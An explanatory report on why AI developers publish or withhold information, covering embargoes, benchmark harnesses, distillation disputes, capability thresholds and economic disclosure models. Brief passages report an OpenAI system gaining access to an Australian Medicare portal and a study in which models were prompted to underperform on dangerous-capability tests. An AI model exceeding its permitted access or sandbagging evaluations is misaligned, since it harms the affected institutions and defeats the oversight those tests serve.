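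Google DeepMind has had to weigh this benefit against the help that publishing gives competitors. In April 2025 the Financial Times, which interviewed current and former researchers, reported that the company had introduced stricter vetting and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. One former researcher thought that being unable to publish would destroy a scientist's career. DeepMind replied that its policies preserved its teams' ability to publish. An embargo is a compromise that makes competitors wait for the method but still lets researchers get credit eventually.

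Still, developers can recruit without publishing much. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees by the end of September 2026, thezvi notes, although it reveals little about how it trains its models. The venture capital firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that engineers were nearly 11 times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic as to go the other way. Pay, company culture and attitudes to safety could all contribute to that ratio, and many engineers never write papers. Shares also matter to recruitment, as Anthropic's listing made thousands of current and former employees millionaires on paper.

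Secrecy can even attract recruits, because employees can use models months before outsiders see them. A developer probably needs to convince researchers that its systems are the best, and it can do this with scores and demonstrations. It has less need to publish the method, though academics who care about open science may disagree.

### A hearing from officials

Few politicians can test a frontier model themselves, so a company that shows them one has their attention. It can describe the problem and propose a solution in the same meeting. In May 2023 Altman demonstrated ChatGPT to about 60 members of the US House of Representatives at a dinner in Washington. He testified to the Senate the next day and proposed that a new agency license the most powerful models.

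Within days of Mythos Preview's announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of large American banks to discuss the model's implications for their security, Bloomberg reported. Earlier warnings about AI and cybersecurity had rarely received attention at that level. A working system that banks could test was presumably more persuasive than another forecast.

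Getting officials' attention does not guarantee influence over policy. Two and a half years after Altman's testimony, CBS News reported that Congress had still passed no law requiring commercial developers to test their models for safety. Officials may also respond in ways the company dislikes, as Anthropic found when the government restricted Claude Fable. Anthropic's S-1 lists regulatory intervention among the risks to its business.

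### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

All four benefits give companies a reason to exaggerate, which they can do without publishing a false number. On 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs AI benchmarks, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. Astra scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in the other.

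The difference came from the harness, the software around a model that passes it information and carries out its actions. The foundation got the lower score with a standard harness that treats every company's models alike, and the higher score with one that had features OpenAI designed to manage which information the model retains during a long task. OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" the benchmark, meaning it leaves almost no room for improvement. That is fair for the higher score, but with the standard harness Astra missed more than a third of the available marks.

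Customers who will use OpenAI's own tools may reasonably care about the 99.9%. Anyone comparing Astra with another company's model should use the 62.7%, which the foundation treats as the like-for-like result. That score was already impressive, at about twice the 30.2% that Claude Opus 5 had scored in July. By emphasising the higher figure, OpenAI encouraged sceptics to discuss the harness when they might have discussed Astra's lead.

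Repeated exaggeration also makes later claims harder to believe. Suppose an official thinks that one new model in five is a major advance, and that companies always announce major advances as such. If they also describe one in ten ordinary models that way, an announcement is true about 71% of the time (0.20 ÷ 0.28). If they do so for half of the ordinary models, the figure falls to 33% (0.20 ÷ 0.60). In the second case, the official has good reason to ignore most announcements, including accurate ones from companies that have never exaggerated.

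The reception of Mythos fits this pattern, since its announcement immediately drew comparisons with GPT-2. But the bank executives still came to the meeting, and Anthropic's partners and the AI Security Institute could try the model for themselves.

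## What does a developer gain by hiding it from rivals, regulators and the public?

Competitors can study any model they can try, and secrecy denies them that help. It can also spare a developer new regulatory duties or public anger. Those gains are harder to defend than denying a rival the chance to profit from a training method, because a regulator cannot protect people from a danger it never learns about.

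### Rivals

A result can save competitors money even if the developer keeps the method secret. AI experiments are expensive and often fail, so a company choosing among ten approaches will spend more on one it knows has worked elsewhere. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. It published charts showing that o1 improved with more reinforcement learning (training that rewards good answers) and with more time to think, but it hid the model's raw reasoning, citing competitive advantage as one reason. Four months later the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model of similar ability. OpenAI's announcement probably helped, though DeepSeek had already published work on reinforcement learning for mathematics.

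Employees also carry ideas from one company to another, and keeping a result out of the newspapers does little to stop this. California law voids most agreements that would stop someone joining a competitor, and researchers bound by confidentiality contracts still remember which experiments failed. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a forum post based partly on conversations with current and former staff, cites a former OpenAI employee who said that breakthroughs tend to "diffuse around informally".

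Distillation trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one, so the copier doesn't need leaked methods or information from employees. The copier sends the stronger model many questions and saves its answers. It then adjusts its own model's weights to make those answers more likely, word by word, when the model is given the same questions. Answers that include the reasoning are especially valuable because the weaker model can learn the steps as well as the conclusion. The copier can also ask the stronger model to grade the weaker one's work and use the grades as rewards in further training. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but most forbid competitors to distil them.

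On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude, which it does not sell in China. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with the model. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these and Moonshot for over 3.4 million. DeepSeek, whose cheap and powerful model had shocked the industry a year earlier, accounted for about 150,000, or roughly 1%.

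Anthropic said it had identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other firms that had seen the same behaviour. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched some of Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

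The evidence is detailed, but Anthropic published only a description of it and kept the underlying logs private, so outsiders cannot check who ran the accounts. The number of exchanges also doesn't show how much of any Chinese model's ability came from Claude. Anthropic had an interest in a high estimate. Liu (2026), in *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*, noted that the company used the findings to argue for American export controls on advanced chips, which it had long supported. Other critics called the complaint hypocritical. Financial Express' *'Anthropic has to pay Billions for Theft'* quoted Elon Musk, who owns a competing developer, accusing Anthropic of stealing training data itself. His accusation has no bearing on whether the accounts were fraudulent, though it may reduce sympathy for Anthropic.

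None of the three companies had replied publicly when TechInformed covered the accusations. The replies that came in July concerned a separate claim, by American officials, that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable 5 and other American models to build Kimi K3. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, quoted a Moonshot employee who joked that the company must have trained a frontier model in the 15 days between the two releases. The short gap is a fair objection to the claim about Fable, but it is weakened by Fable's having been available in June before Anthropic withdrew it. Moonshot could also have copied older Claude models. China's commerce ministry said the Americans had no evidence and that many American companies distilled Chinese models, according to a translation in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

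The dispute grew in September, when three American security agencies issued a joint warning about Chinese distillation. Beijing said the warning had no factual or legal basis, as Sinocism's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* records. OpenAI then accused Moonshot of distillation, as Ruberry (2026) reports in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributed new campaigns to seven Chinese developers and gave totals for five of them. The figures in the table cover different periods, so adding them would not give a meaningful total.

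| Developer | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None reported | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Zhipu | None reported | Over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | None reported | Over 400,000 in 20 days |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No total given |
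| SenseTime | None reported | No total given |

Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or its successor, Mythos 5, neither of which the public could use. The company might have missed some, but copiers who cannot send a model questions have no answers to train on. Withholding a model therefore protects it against distillation, but the developer loses the sales it would have made. This protects only the newest system, since copiers can still use public models that are a few months behind it.

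### Regulators

Many AI safety rules, including the policies companies write for themselves, depend on capability thresholds. If a model can do something dangerous, such as help a novice make a biological weapon, the developer must add safeguards, tell somebody or delay the release. This sensibly avoids burdening harmless models. But the developer usually runs the tests, and a result above the threshold costs it money.

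Suppose there is a 50% chance that a new model has crossed a threshold for dangerous capability, and that discovering this would cause a delay costing the company $1 billion. If the model has crossed it, a thorough test has a 90% chance of detecting this and a weak test 40%. The expected cost of delay is $450 million with the thorough test and $200 million with the weak one, but the weak test raises the chance of unknowingly releasing a dangerous model from 5% to 30%. With these invented numbers, the weak test saves the company money whenever a missed danger would cost it less than the $1 billion delay. Lawsuits and a ruined reputation might well cost more. Still, much of the harm from an attack would fall on people outside the company, who have no say in the choice of test.

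Late reporting can benefit a developer for the same reason. If a duty begins when a company concludes that its model has crossed a threshold, the company gains time by continuing to study the question. A careful company with ambiguous data would also keep studying, so an outsider may be unable to tell whether a company is stalling or being careful. Anthropic was still evaluating whether it had reached "dramatic acceleration" when Ajeya Cotra concluded that it had. Their disagreement shows that the threshold is hard to apply, not that Anthropic was stalling.

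Firms in other industries are known to have adapted to thresholds and tests. The economists Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found in 2016 that unusually many French firms stopped growing just short of 50 employees, the size at which several labour regulations begin to apply. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted fitting diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution while the test was running.

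An AI developer could do something similar. In 2024 Teun van der Weij and colleagues showed that language models could be prompted to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge while still doing well on general ones. Their study doesn't show that any company has used this technique to evade a rule. Developers have also sometimes reported late. Google, for example, published a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after it made the model available in March 2025. Google called the earlier release experimental, and the delay alone doesn't show whether the company was avoiding scrutiny.

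The suspicion that frontier developers deliberately test weakly to stay below a threshold rests mostly on their incentive to do so. Some evidence points the other way, since in May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 before it had established that its policy required them. Fear of state control may give companies another reason to hide what their systems can do. After the government restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* suggested that American companies might be wary of showing off their best systems, but the reporters inferred this and quoted no company saying so.

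### The public

The public was uneasy about AI well before Mythos. In a Pew Research Center survey of American adults in June 2025, 50% were more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life, up from 37% in 2021, and only 10% were more excited than concerned. In Pew's survey of 25 countries that year, a median of 34% were more concerned and 16% were more excited. Gallup found that 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if these slowed development. These polls predate the incidents of 2026, so the public may be more alarmed now.

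Voters who worry about AI can press for restrictions and oppose new data centres, and worried customers can stop buying. A developer therefore has some reason to avoid frightening them, particularly with an accident it could have prevented. But the polls don't show that developers act on that reason. Anthropic publicised the dangers of Mythos despite the same public worry, and presumably expected some readers to be impressed as well as afraid.

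It is hard to infer a developer's motive from when it discloses an incident. In June 2026 an OpenAI system gained access to a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. The notification came at least ten weeks after the access, but for much of that time OpenAI did not know about it. The delay it could have avoided lasted between 10 and 40 days, depending on when in August it found out.

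OpenAI may have delayed to avoid bad publicity, or because its staff needed time to establish what the system had reached and whom to tell. Internal messages and the date when OpenAI's investigators confirmed the main facts could help explain the delay. Whatever the reason, the Australian government could not use the information to check its own systems until OpenAI provided it.

### Safety research that stays inside

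Developers also withhold research intended to make AI safer, although some say they want the whole industry to be safe. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work went unpublished. *On closed-door AI safety research* presents his account alongside conflicting ones. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, said the company published most of its work on existential risk, but admitted that he might be unusually good at ignoring pressure. Steven Adler, another former employee, recalled resistance to several projects that would have drawn attention to such risks.

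Former Google DeepMind researchers told the Financial Times that the company had become wary of publishing papers that might make its Gemini models look less capable or less safe than competitors' models. Two researchers at Anthropic described a more permissive policy, in which staff weighed a paper's usefulness against the work of preparing it. These are only a handful of accounts, the oldest from 2023, and nobody has measured how much safety research any of these companies withholds.

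A developer might keep a safety technique secret to become known as the only safe company, or to comply with a future law before its competitors can. It might also hide a technique it considers too expensive to use, since people would ask why its own products lacked it. Self-driving car companies are a partial precedent. In 2025 interviews with people in that industry, Sandhaus and colleagues found that companies treated safety knowledge as a competitive advantage and were reluctant to share crash data.

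But most of the unpublished work probably has a mundane explanation, as the post itself concedes. Writing a good paper takes weeks, many improvements are too small to interest a journal, and researchers at a company that releases models every few months have other things to do. Whatever the reason, other companies may release models without a safeguard that already exists, and outside researchers may spend months rediscovering it.

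### Secrecy that protects people

Some information is dangerous enough to justify keeping it secret. Instructions for defeating a model's safeguards could help criminals misuse it, and details of where a company stores its weights could help a thief steal them. Publishing training methods may help less careful developers advance faster, and Anthropic gave this as one of its two reasons for redacting METR's report. Safety research can also help those developers, because a technique for understanding a model may suggest how to improve it.

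Over decades, computer security specialists have learned to distrust similar arguments for secrecy. Their distrust follows a principle from 1883, when the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy obtained its design. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, apply this tradition to AI. They accept that hiding a well-built system can make an attacker's work harder, but they object to secrecy as the main defence because it gives the system's owners false confidence and keeps out people who might have found the flaws. An attacker may still find a flaw that nobody has published.

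AI has further weakened obscurity as a defence. After criminals used Claude to search for exposed passwords and unpatched machines, Anthropic concluded that obscurity no longer protects anything connected to the internet.

The objection applies most strongly to faults that someone can repair. Under coordinated disclosure, security researchers usually report a flaw to the manufacturer in private, allow time for a fix and then publish. Anthropic followed similar reasoning when it released Mythos Preview early to selected partners, giving them time to patch their software. But no patch can stop a rival from using a training method once it is public. Stolen weights are worse still, since their owner cannot change them the way a bank changes a stolen password. Secrecy about methods and weights can therefore be reasonable even for someone who accepts Kerckhoffs' principle, which allows for a secret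 key.

### Telling protective from self-serving secrecy

To judge whether safety justifies secrecy, outsiders can first ask what a hostile reader could do with the missing information. Safety clearly justifies withholding step-by-step instructions for a cyberattack. It usually doesn't justify hiding the fact that a safeguard failed, at least once the company has repaired it, because disclosure would embarrass the company far more than it would help an attacker.

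Comparing what a company hides with what it publishes can also reveal its motives. A company that fears giving criminals ideas should be as careful with an impressive demonstration as with an embarrassing test result. If it publishes the demonstration but withholds the test result on safety grounds, that fear is probably not its only reason.

Secrecy meant to prevent harm should still let someone who can act on the information see it, such as a regulator or an independent reviewer. It should usually also end, either on a set date or after an event such as the release of a patch. A company's willingness to lose money is some evidence that its secrecy is protective, though it may be giving up sales now to protect a larger lead later.

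By these standards, Anthropic had a good case for withholding details of the unrepaired flaws that Mythos found, because attackers could have used those details and the people able to fix the flaws could see them. OpenAI had a weaker case for withholding GPT-4's methods, because it did not say when its silence would end and gave competition as part of the reason. The Medicare delay is harder to judge. OpenAI did tell the government, but a private warning in August would not have helped attackers, so the case for waiting depends on how much the company still had to find out.

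## If silence looks like weakness, why does anyone stay silent?

In 1981 two American economists, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, separately showed that hiding a poor result may not help a company pass for average at all. If buyers know that a company could prove how good its product is, they take silence as a sign of a bad product, so any company with something better to show has a reason to show it. AI developers still keep a great deal to themselves, so at least one of the argument's assumptions must be wrong for them.

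### How silence unravels

Suppose five AI companies are worth 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 to an investor who knows everything about their models. Investors know these values but not which company has which, so they will pay 60, the average, for a company that reveals nothing. The companies worth 80 and 100 can get a higher price by publishing proof of their value. Investors then realise that the silent companies are worth 20, 40 or 60 and cut their offer to 40. The company worth 60 now publishes, the offer falls to 30, and the company worth 40 publishes too. Only the company worth 20 stays silent, so investors can work out its value.

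*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains the logic with a seller of apples. A buyer can see that a box holds at most 100 apples and knows that the seller has counted them. If the seller promises at least six, the buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. Vague claims are therefore no better at misleading people than silence. The argument holds even for a monopolist that sells to each customer only once, the seller with the most to gain from deception.

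Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can hide any of several facts about a product but cannot misreport them. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism", assuming that anything missing is as unfavourable as it could be. The salesman then does best by reporting everything that matters.

Both results rest on strong assumptions. They assume that companies cannot lie, because buyers can check their claims for free, that publishing costs nothing, and that nobody uses the information against the company. The audience must know that the company has the evidence and be shrewd enough to ask why the company is hiding it. Everyone must also agree on which results are good, and the company must want only the highest price it can get today. Grossman warned that unraveling would fail if disclosure were costly, and urged readers to treat his case against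 compulsory disclosure "with extreme caution".

Grossman also considered products whose quality is too expensive to check before the sale. A seller can then offer a warranty, which costs the maker of a bad product more because it pays out more often. Grossman's example was a lawyer who charges $10,000 for winning a case and only $1,000 for losing it. An AI developer could similarly charge only for tasks its model completes, which would suit code that either passes its tests or fails. But it could hardly offer a credible warranty against a catastrophe that, as Anthropic told investors, the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover.

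### When proof is expensive

In 1983 the accounting researcher Robert Verrecchia added a cost of disclosure, which the company incurs only if it reveals what it knows. This cost can include an auditor's fee and harm from competitors. AI developers usually worry more about the competitors.

Suppose a company's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and disclosure costs c. Companies worth more than some threshold, t, disclose, and the rest stay silent. Investors value a silent company at t/2, the average for companies worth between 0 and t. At the threshold, the two choices are equally good. A company worth t keeps t − c if it discloses and gets t/2 if it does not, so t − c = t/2, and t = 2c. *Costly Disclosures in a Voluntary Disclosure Model with an Opponent* (Suijs, 1999) gives the same solution.

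If disclosure costs 15, companies worth less than 30 stay silent, and investors value each of them at 15. A company worth 31 discloses because it keeps 16 after paying the cost, but one worth 29 would keep only 14, so it stays silent. Investors still treat silence as bad news, but they no longer conclude that a silent company is the worst one. Once the cost reaches 50, no company discloses.

Companies may be worse off for having the choice to disclose. In *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, slides for a Stanford course, Smith points out that disclosure cannot change the average price, because strong companies gain only what weak ones lose. The cost of disclosing therefore reduces what companies receive on average. In the example, 70% of companies pay 15 each, which lowers the average from 50 to 39.5. A company that doesn't yet know how good its next model will be would do better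 to commit to never disclosing. Other people may still benefit from disclosure, particularly if the cost is that competitors learn something useful.

Zhu notes in slides about the model, *Verrecchia (1983)*, that the cost of disclosure can also fall with time. A training method is worth less to rivals once they have found something similar. If c falls from 15 to 5, the threshold drops from 30 to 10, and companies publish results they had held back. Google DeepMind's six-month embargo on some papers makes sense on this view, because waiting makes the method less valuable to competitors while still allowing the work to be published.

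### When there may be nothing to show

Companies also withhold information that would be of no use to a competitor, and costs don't explain why. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) examines this problem, using managers' annual earnings forecasts as an example. One of its explanations is that investors may not know whether a manager has any information, so a manager with bad news can pass for one who has no news.

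Suppose disclosure is free, but half of all companies have no evidence of their own value and cannot prove that they have none. These companies stay silent and are worth 50 on average. Companies that have evidence hide it if they are worth less than some threshold t, and those that hide it are worth t/2 on average. Investors cannot tell the two groups apart, so they value any silent company at the average across both, (25 + t²/400) / (0.5 + t/200). A company worth exactly t does equally well by disclosing or staying silent, so this average must equal t. That simplifies to t² + 200t = 10,000, which gives a t of about 41.4.

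A company that knows it is worth 20 can therefore sell its shares as if it were worth 41.4. Companies with no evidence also sell at that price, though investors would value them at 50 if they could prove they had none. The threshold is still about 24 if only one company in ten lacks evidence, and about 9 if only one in a hundred does.

A developer's silence about dangerous capabilities doesn't necessarily mean that it is hiding a bad test result. If it publishes no result on biological weapons, it may have had a worrying one, or it may never have run the test. A developer that never ran the test cannot easily prove that, but outsiders may still find it believable because testing is expensive and difficult. Publishing a result would prove that the test was run.

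Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, extended Dye's model and suggested how investors might catch a manager withholding news. If investors learn bad news from another source, the manager may publish information showing that matters are less serious than they fear. An AI developer could be caught this way if it responded to an accident by releasing a fairly reassuring safety test dated several months earlier.

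### When the strongest companies hide too

In these models of disclosure, only companies with poor results stay silent. But a developer with an exceptional system has more reason to worry about copying, state control and public alarm than one with a mediocre system. If disclosure is riskier for companies with the best results, they may stay silent too.

The following example is this reference's own. Company values are again spread evenly from 0 to 100. Disclosure is free for companies worth up to 80 but costs 60 above that level, perhaps because the government restricts the model or rivals try hard to copy it. Suppose every company worth less than t or more than 80 stays silent. The silent companies then form two groups, one t points wide with an average value of t/2, and one 20 points wide with an average of 90. Their combined average value is (t²/2 + 1,800) / (t + 20). A company worth exactly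 t must be indifferent between disclosing and staying silent, so t equals that average. This simplifies to t² + 40t = 3,600, and t is about 43.2.

| Company's value | What it keeps if it discloses | What it gets if silent | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 43.2 | Silence |
| 50 | 50 | 43.2 | Disclosure |
| 80 | 80 | 43.2 | Disclosure |
| 90 | 30 | 43.2 | Silence |
| 100 | 40 | 43.2 | Silence |

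Companies in the middle of the range disclose, while the weakest and strongest stay silent. The strongest company, worth 100, is valued at 43.2 when it stays silent, but it would keep only 40 if it disclosed. It would disclose if the cost of doing so fell below about 57.

Other outcomes are also possible. If everyone expected full disclosure, investors could take an unexpected silence as a sign that the company was worthless. A company just above 80 would then keep about 20 by disclosing and get nothing by staying silent, so it would disclose too.

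Alfred Wagenhofer published a more general model of this kind in 1990. As Suijs explains, Wagenhofer's company faces an opponent, such as a competitor, that will act against it if it believes the company's value is above a certain level. The company may then hide bad news, and also good news that is not good enough to be worth the opponent's reaction. Hiding works only if the average value of the silent companies is below the level at which the opponent acts, as in the example, where 43.2 is well below 80. But Suijs adds that Wagenhofer's model allows such outcomes fairly infrequently, whereas it always allows full disclosure. Full disclosure is no longer possible if publishing has even a small fixed cost.

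Strong companies also can't hide by staying silent unless weaker ones stay silent too. Orhun (2011), in *Voluntary Disclosure with a Potential Competitor*, modelled an established company that knows the demand for its product and its own costs. A company with high demand and high costs is the most attractive to a new competitor, so it wants to hide. Every other type of company discloses to avoid being mistaken for it, so its silence reveals its type.

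The leading AI developers may also find it hard to hide a strong system by staying silent. If Anthropic stopped publishing test scores, few people would conclude that its models had become weak, since they could still use the ones on sale. They would more likely suspect that it was hiding something. A young company with no public record could probably hide a strong system more easily.

### One announcement, several audiences

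In 1988 Robert Gertner, Robert Gibbons and David Scharfstein analysed a company that raises money while a competitor watches the terms. Revealing the company's quality to investors brings no gain on average, for the reason Smith gives, but revealing it to the competitor may change the company's product profits. Gertner and his colleagues found that, in the outcomes they considered reasonable, this effect decided whether good and bad companies revealed their quality or looked alike.

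Two years later, Masako Darrough and Neal Stoughton studied a company that wants a high share price but also wants to keep one potential competitor out of its market. According to Smith, the company discloses everything if the competitor is already optimistic about the market or can enter cheaply. The competitor will probably enter anyway, so the company may as well impress its investors. If the competitor is pessimistic or entry is expensive, good news could persuade it to enter, so the company may stay silent.

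By late 2026 most technology companies were already convinced that frontier AI was worth pursuing. Hiding a good benchmark score was unlikely to make Google or Meta leave the market, so a developer lost little by showing its score to investors. It still had reason to hide its training methods.

Smith similarly distinguishes news about one company from news about a whole market. Proof that a company has cut its own costs may discourage competitors, whereas proof that customers want a new product may attract them. An innovation can have both effects. *The Effects of Disclosure Regulation of an Innovative Firm* models a rival that is discouraged when it learns of a more efficient process but can also copy part of it. Rivals may also respond by racing, which affects whether disclosure benefits the company.

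### Proving a lead without giving it away

This problem is most acute for a company that needs outside money. Sudipto Bhattacharya and Jay Ritter, the finance professor who later commented on Anthropic's long list of risks, studied it in 1983. In their model, a company is competing to complete an invention and must convince investors that it has valuable knowledge, but anything it publishes also helps its rivals. They showed that the company can publish part of what it knows and let investors infer the rest. A company with more knowledge can give more away and still compete, so investors can use the amount it publishes to judge how much it has kept.

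Suppose a new kind of model requires ten discoveries, and one company has made eight of them while another has made three. The leader can publish four, which its rival cannot match, and still keep four secret. Publishing a fifth might raise its share price more, but would also help the other company finish. The leader should stop publishing when another disclosure would hurt its competitive position more than the extra funding would help.

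OpenAI published charts of o1's improvement but hid the model's raw reasoning. In *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, Dye (1986) offers a theory of such selective disclosure by managers who hold both sensitive and harmless information.

AI developers have a further advantage over Bhattacharya and Ritter's inventor, because they can often show what their knowledge produces without revealing the knowledge itself, as OpenAI did with its mathematics manuscripts.

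### Evidence from other industries

Salad dressing provides one of the clearest tests of unraveling. The economist Alan Mathios compared dressings sold before and after American law made nutrition labels compulsory in the mid-1990s. Before the law, the low-fat dressings carried labels voluntarily and most of the fattier ones did not, as the theory predicts. But the dressings without labels varied widely in fat content, and the fattiest lost market share once labels were required, so shoppers evidently had not assumed the worst about every bottle without a label.

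Film studios have profited from similar trust. They sometimes refuse to show a film to critics before it opens, usually because it is bad. In 2012 Alexander Brown, Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo reported that such films earned at least 10% more at the American box office than comparable films that critics had seen in advance. Some filmgoers apparently didn't ask why there were no reviews.

Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin (2021) isolated the same mistake in a laboratory experiment. One player saw a number and chose whether to show it to another, who had to guess it. The first player earned more when the guess was higher. First players tended to show high numbers and hide low ones, and the guessers were not suspicious enough of hidden numbers unless they received repeated feedback. Professional investors get plenty of feedback, so they should do better than the public, but they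 too may struggle with an unfamiliar kind of disclosure.

Luca and Jonathan Smith found in a 2015 study of 240 MBA programmes' websites that middle-ranked schools were the most likely to display their rankings and top schools the least likely. The top schools had no obvious reason to fear copying or regulation. They probably assumed that applicants already knew how good they were and that boasting might look insecure. A strong AI company could be silent for the same reason, so its silence alone would not show that it was hiding something from a government or a rival.

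Most evidence that companies withhold information because disclosing it would hurt them comes from cases in which they clearly have the information. Smith lists studies of companies that redact contracts in their filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission, and of managers who refuse to answer questions about amounts of money, places and dates. Managers who redact a contract must know what it says, so Dye's explanation, that outsiders can't tell whether managers have the information, cannot account for their silence. Fear of helping competitors is a plausible reason, although managers may also use it as an excuse to hide poor performance.

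Standard disclosure models do worst with bad news, which managers often publish voluntarily. Jeremy Bertomeu, Iván Marinovic and Paul Ma (2020) found that these models could not explain how often managers issue unfavourable forecasts. Smith suggests that managers may want a reputation for candour, or may fear lawsuits if investors discover bad news later. Both reasons could apply to Anthropic's admission that it had been slow to notice when its research accelerated. A theory in which companies care only about today's share price would not predict that admission.

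### How well AI fits the assumptions

Unraveling should be strongest where outsiders can easily check a claim and rivals gain little from it. Public benchmark scores come closest to meeting both conditions, and developers publish some for nearly every model they sell. Claims about the speed of internal research are much harder to check without access like METR's. Claims about training methods are harder still, because the evidence that would convince an expert is often the information a competitor wants. Verrecchia's theory, that firms stay silent because disclosure would help competitors, therefore better explains secrecy about methods. Dye's theory, that firms can stay silent because outsiders don't know whether they have anything to disclose, better explains missing safety tests.

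Verrecchia's original model assumes that disclosure costs everyone the same, which is unrealistic for AI. Verrecchia, Kim and Taylor (2020), in *Voluntary Disclosure when Private Information and Proprietary Costs are Jointly Determined*, later considered companies for which disclosure costs more when they have more private information. A developer several months ahead of its rivals fits that description, since it has more to tell investors but would also teach its competitors more by disclosing it.

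Benchmark scores create a different problem, because developers can choose which ones to publish. Milgrom considered a buyer who has time to hear only a few facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those reported. This assumption protects the buyer only if he knows how many facts the salesman could choose from.

Suppose a mediocre model's scores on 20 tests are spread at random between 0 and 100. Its average is about 50, but if the developer publishes only the best five scores, those will average about 86. Readers who know that the developer ran 20 tests can allow for this, but those who think it ran only five will badly overrate the model. Developers can run hundreds of tests in many set-ups, so even experts may not know how much to discount the published scores. Having independent testers choose the tests removes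 much of this advantage.

Better-informed investors can also make silence harder to maintain. Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* found that companies reveal more as investors become more likely to be informed. Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith's *Disclosing to Informed Traders* (2023) likewise found that public information can encourage companies to disclose more, even though it might seem to make their own disclosures unnecessary. Outside estimates of AI progress may therefore lead developers to disclose more.

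Grossman expected that if sellers had to reveal every material fact and feared lawsuits for missing one, they would publish so much that buyers would struggle to find what mattered. Anthropic's 93 pages of risk factors fit that description fairly well.

The assumption that fails most clearly for AI is that everyone agrees on what counts as good news. Suppose a developer withholds the result of a test of whether its model can break into computer networks. A security company thinking of buying the model may assume it did badly, while a government agency may fear it did well. Each assumes the result it would like least, so silence hurts the developer with both. Publishing a high score would please the company but confirm the agency's fears.

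Separate private briefings partly solve this problem, though a listed company has less freedom to give them. Under the US rule Regulation FD, Anthropic generally cannot give important unpublished information to selected shareholders or analysts unless they agree to keep it confidential. The rule does not stop it from briefing a security agency privately.

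## Does revealing progress slow a race or speed it up?

A company that learns it is far behind may give up, while one that learns it is only slightly behind may hurry and skip safety work. The effect of an announcement on a race therefore depends on which rivals hear it and how far behind they are.

### How a laggard responds

Suppose staying in a race costs $10 billion and winning is worth $100 billion. A company that thinks it has a 30% chance of winning will stay. If it learns from a rival's announcement that its chance is only 5%, its expected prize falls to $5 billion and it should leave. If second place is worth $20 billion, however, the same company can expect $24 billion and should stay. But it has less reason to gamble on an unsafe shortcut, because it could lose the $20 billion.

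The laggard's chances also depend on whether news of the leader's progress helps it catch up. OpenAI's announcement of o1, for example, probably encouraged competitors more than OpenAI's lead discouraged them.

Hostility makes a laggard more dangerous because a state that dreads its enemy's victory gains little from coming second. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found that a weak or only moderately hostile laggard holds back from a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Between bitter enemies, a wide gap can increase the danger because the laggard may see a gamble as its only chance.

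A state that wrongly believes a rival is close can race as hard as if the rival really were. The United States built the atomic bomb partly because it feared that Germany was ahead, and Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail. But evidence that a rival is behind may come too late to stop a project. By late 1944 Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, yet the Manhattan Project continued, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat was almost alone in leaving it.

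### Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the best-known argument that information makes an AI race more dangerous. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to that team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

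A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it and 1 − e to the other teams, where e measures the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0, so when e is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

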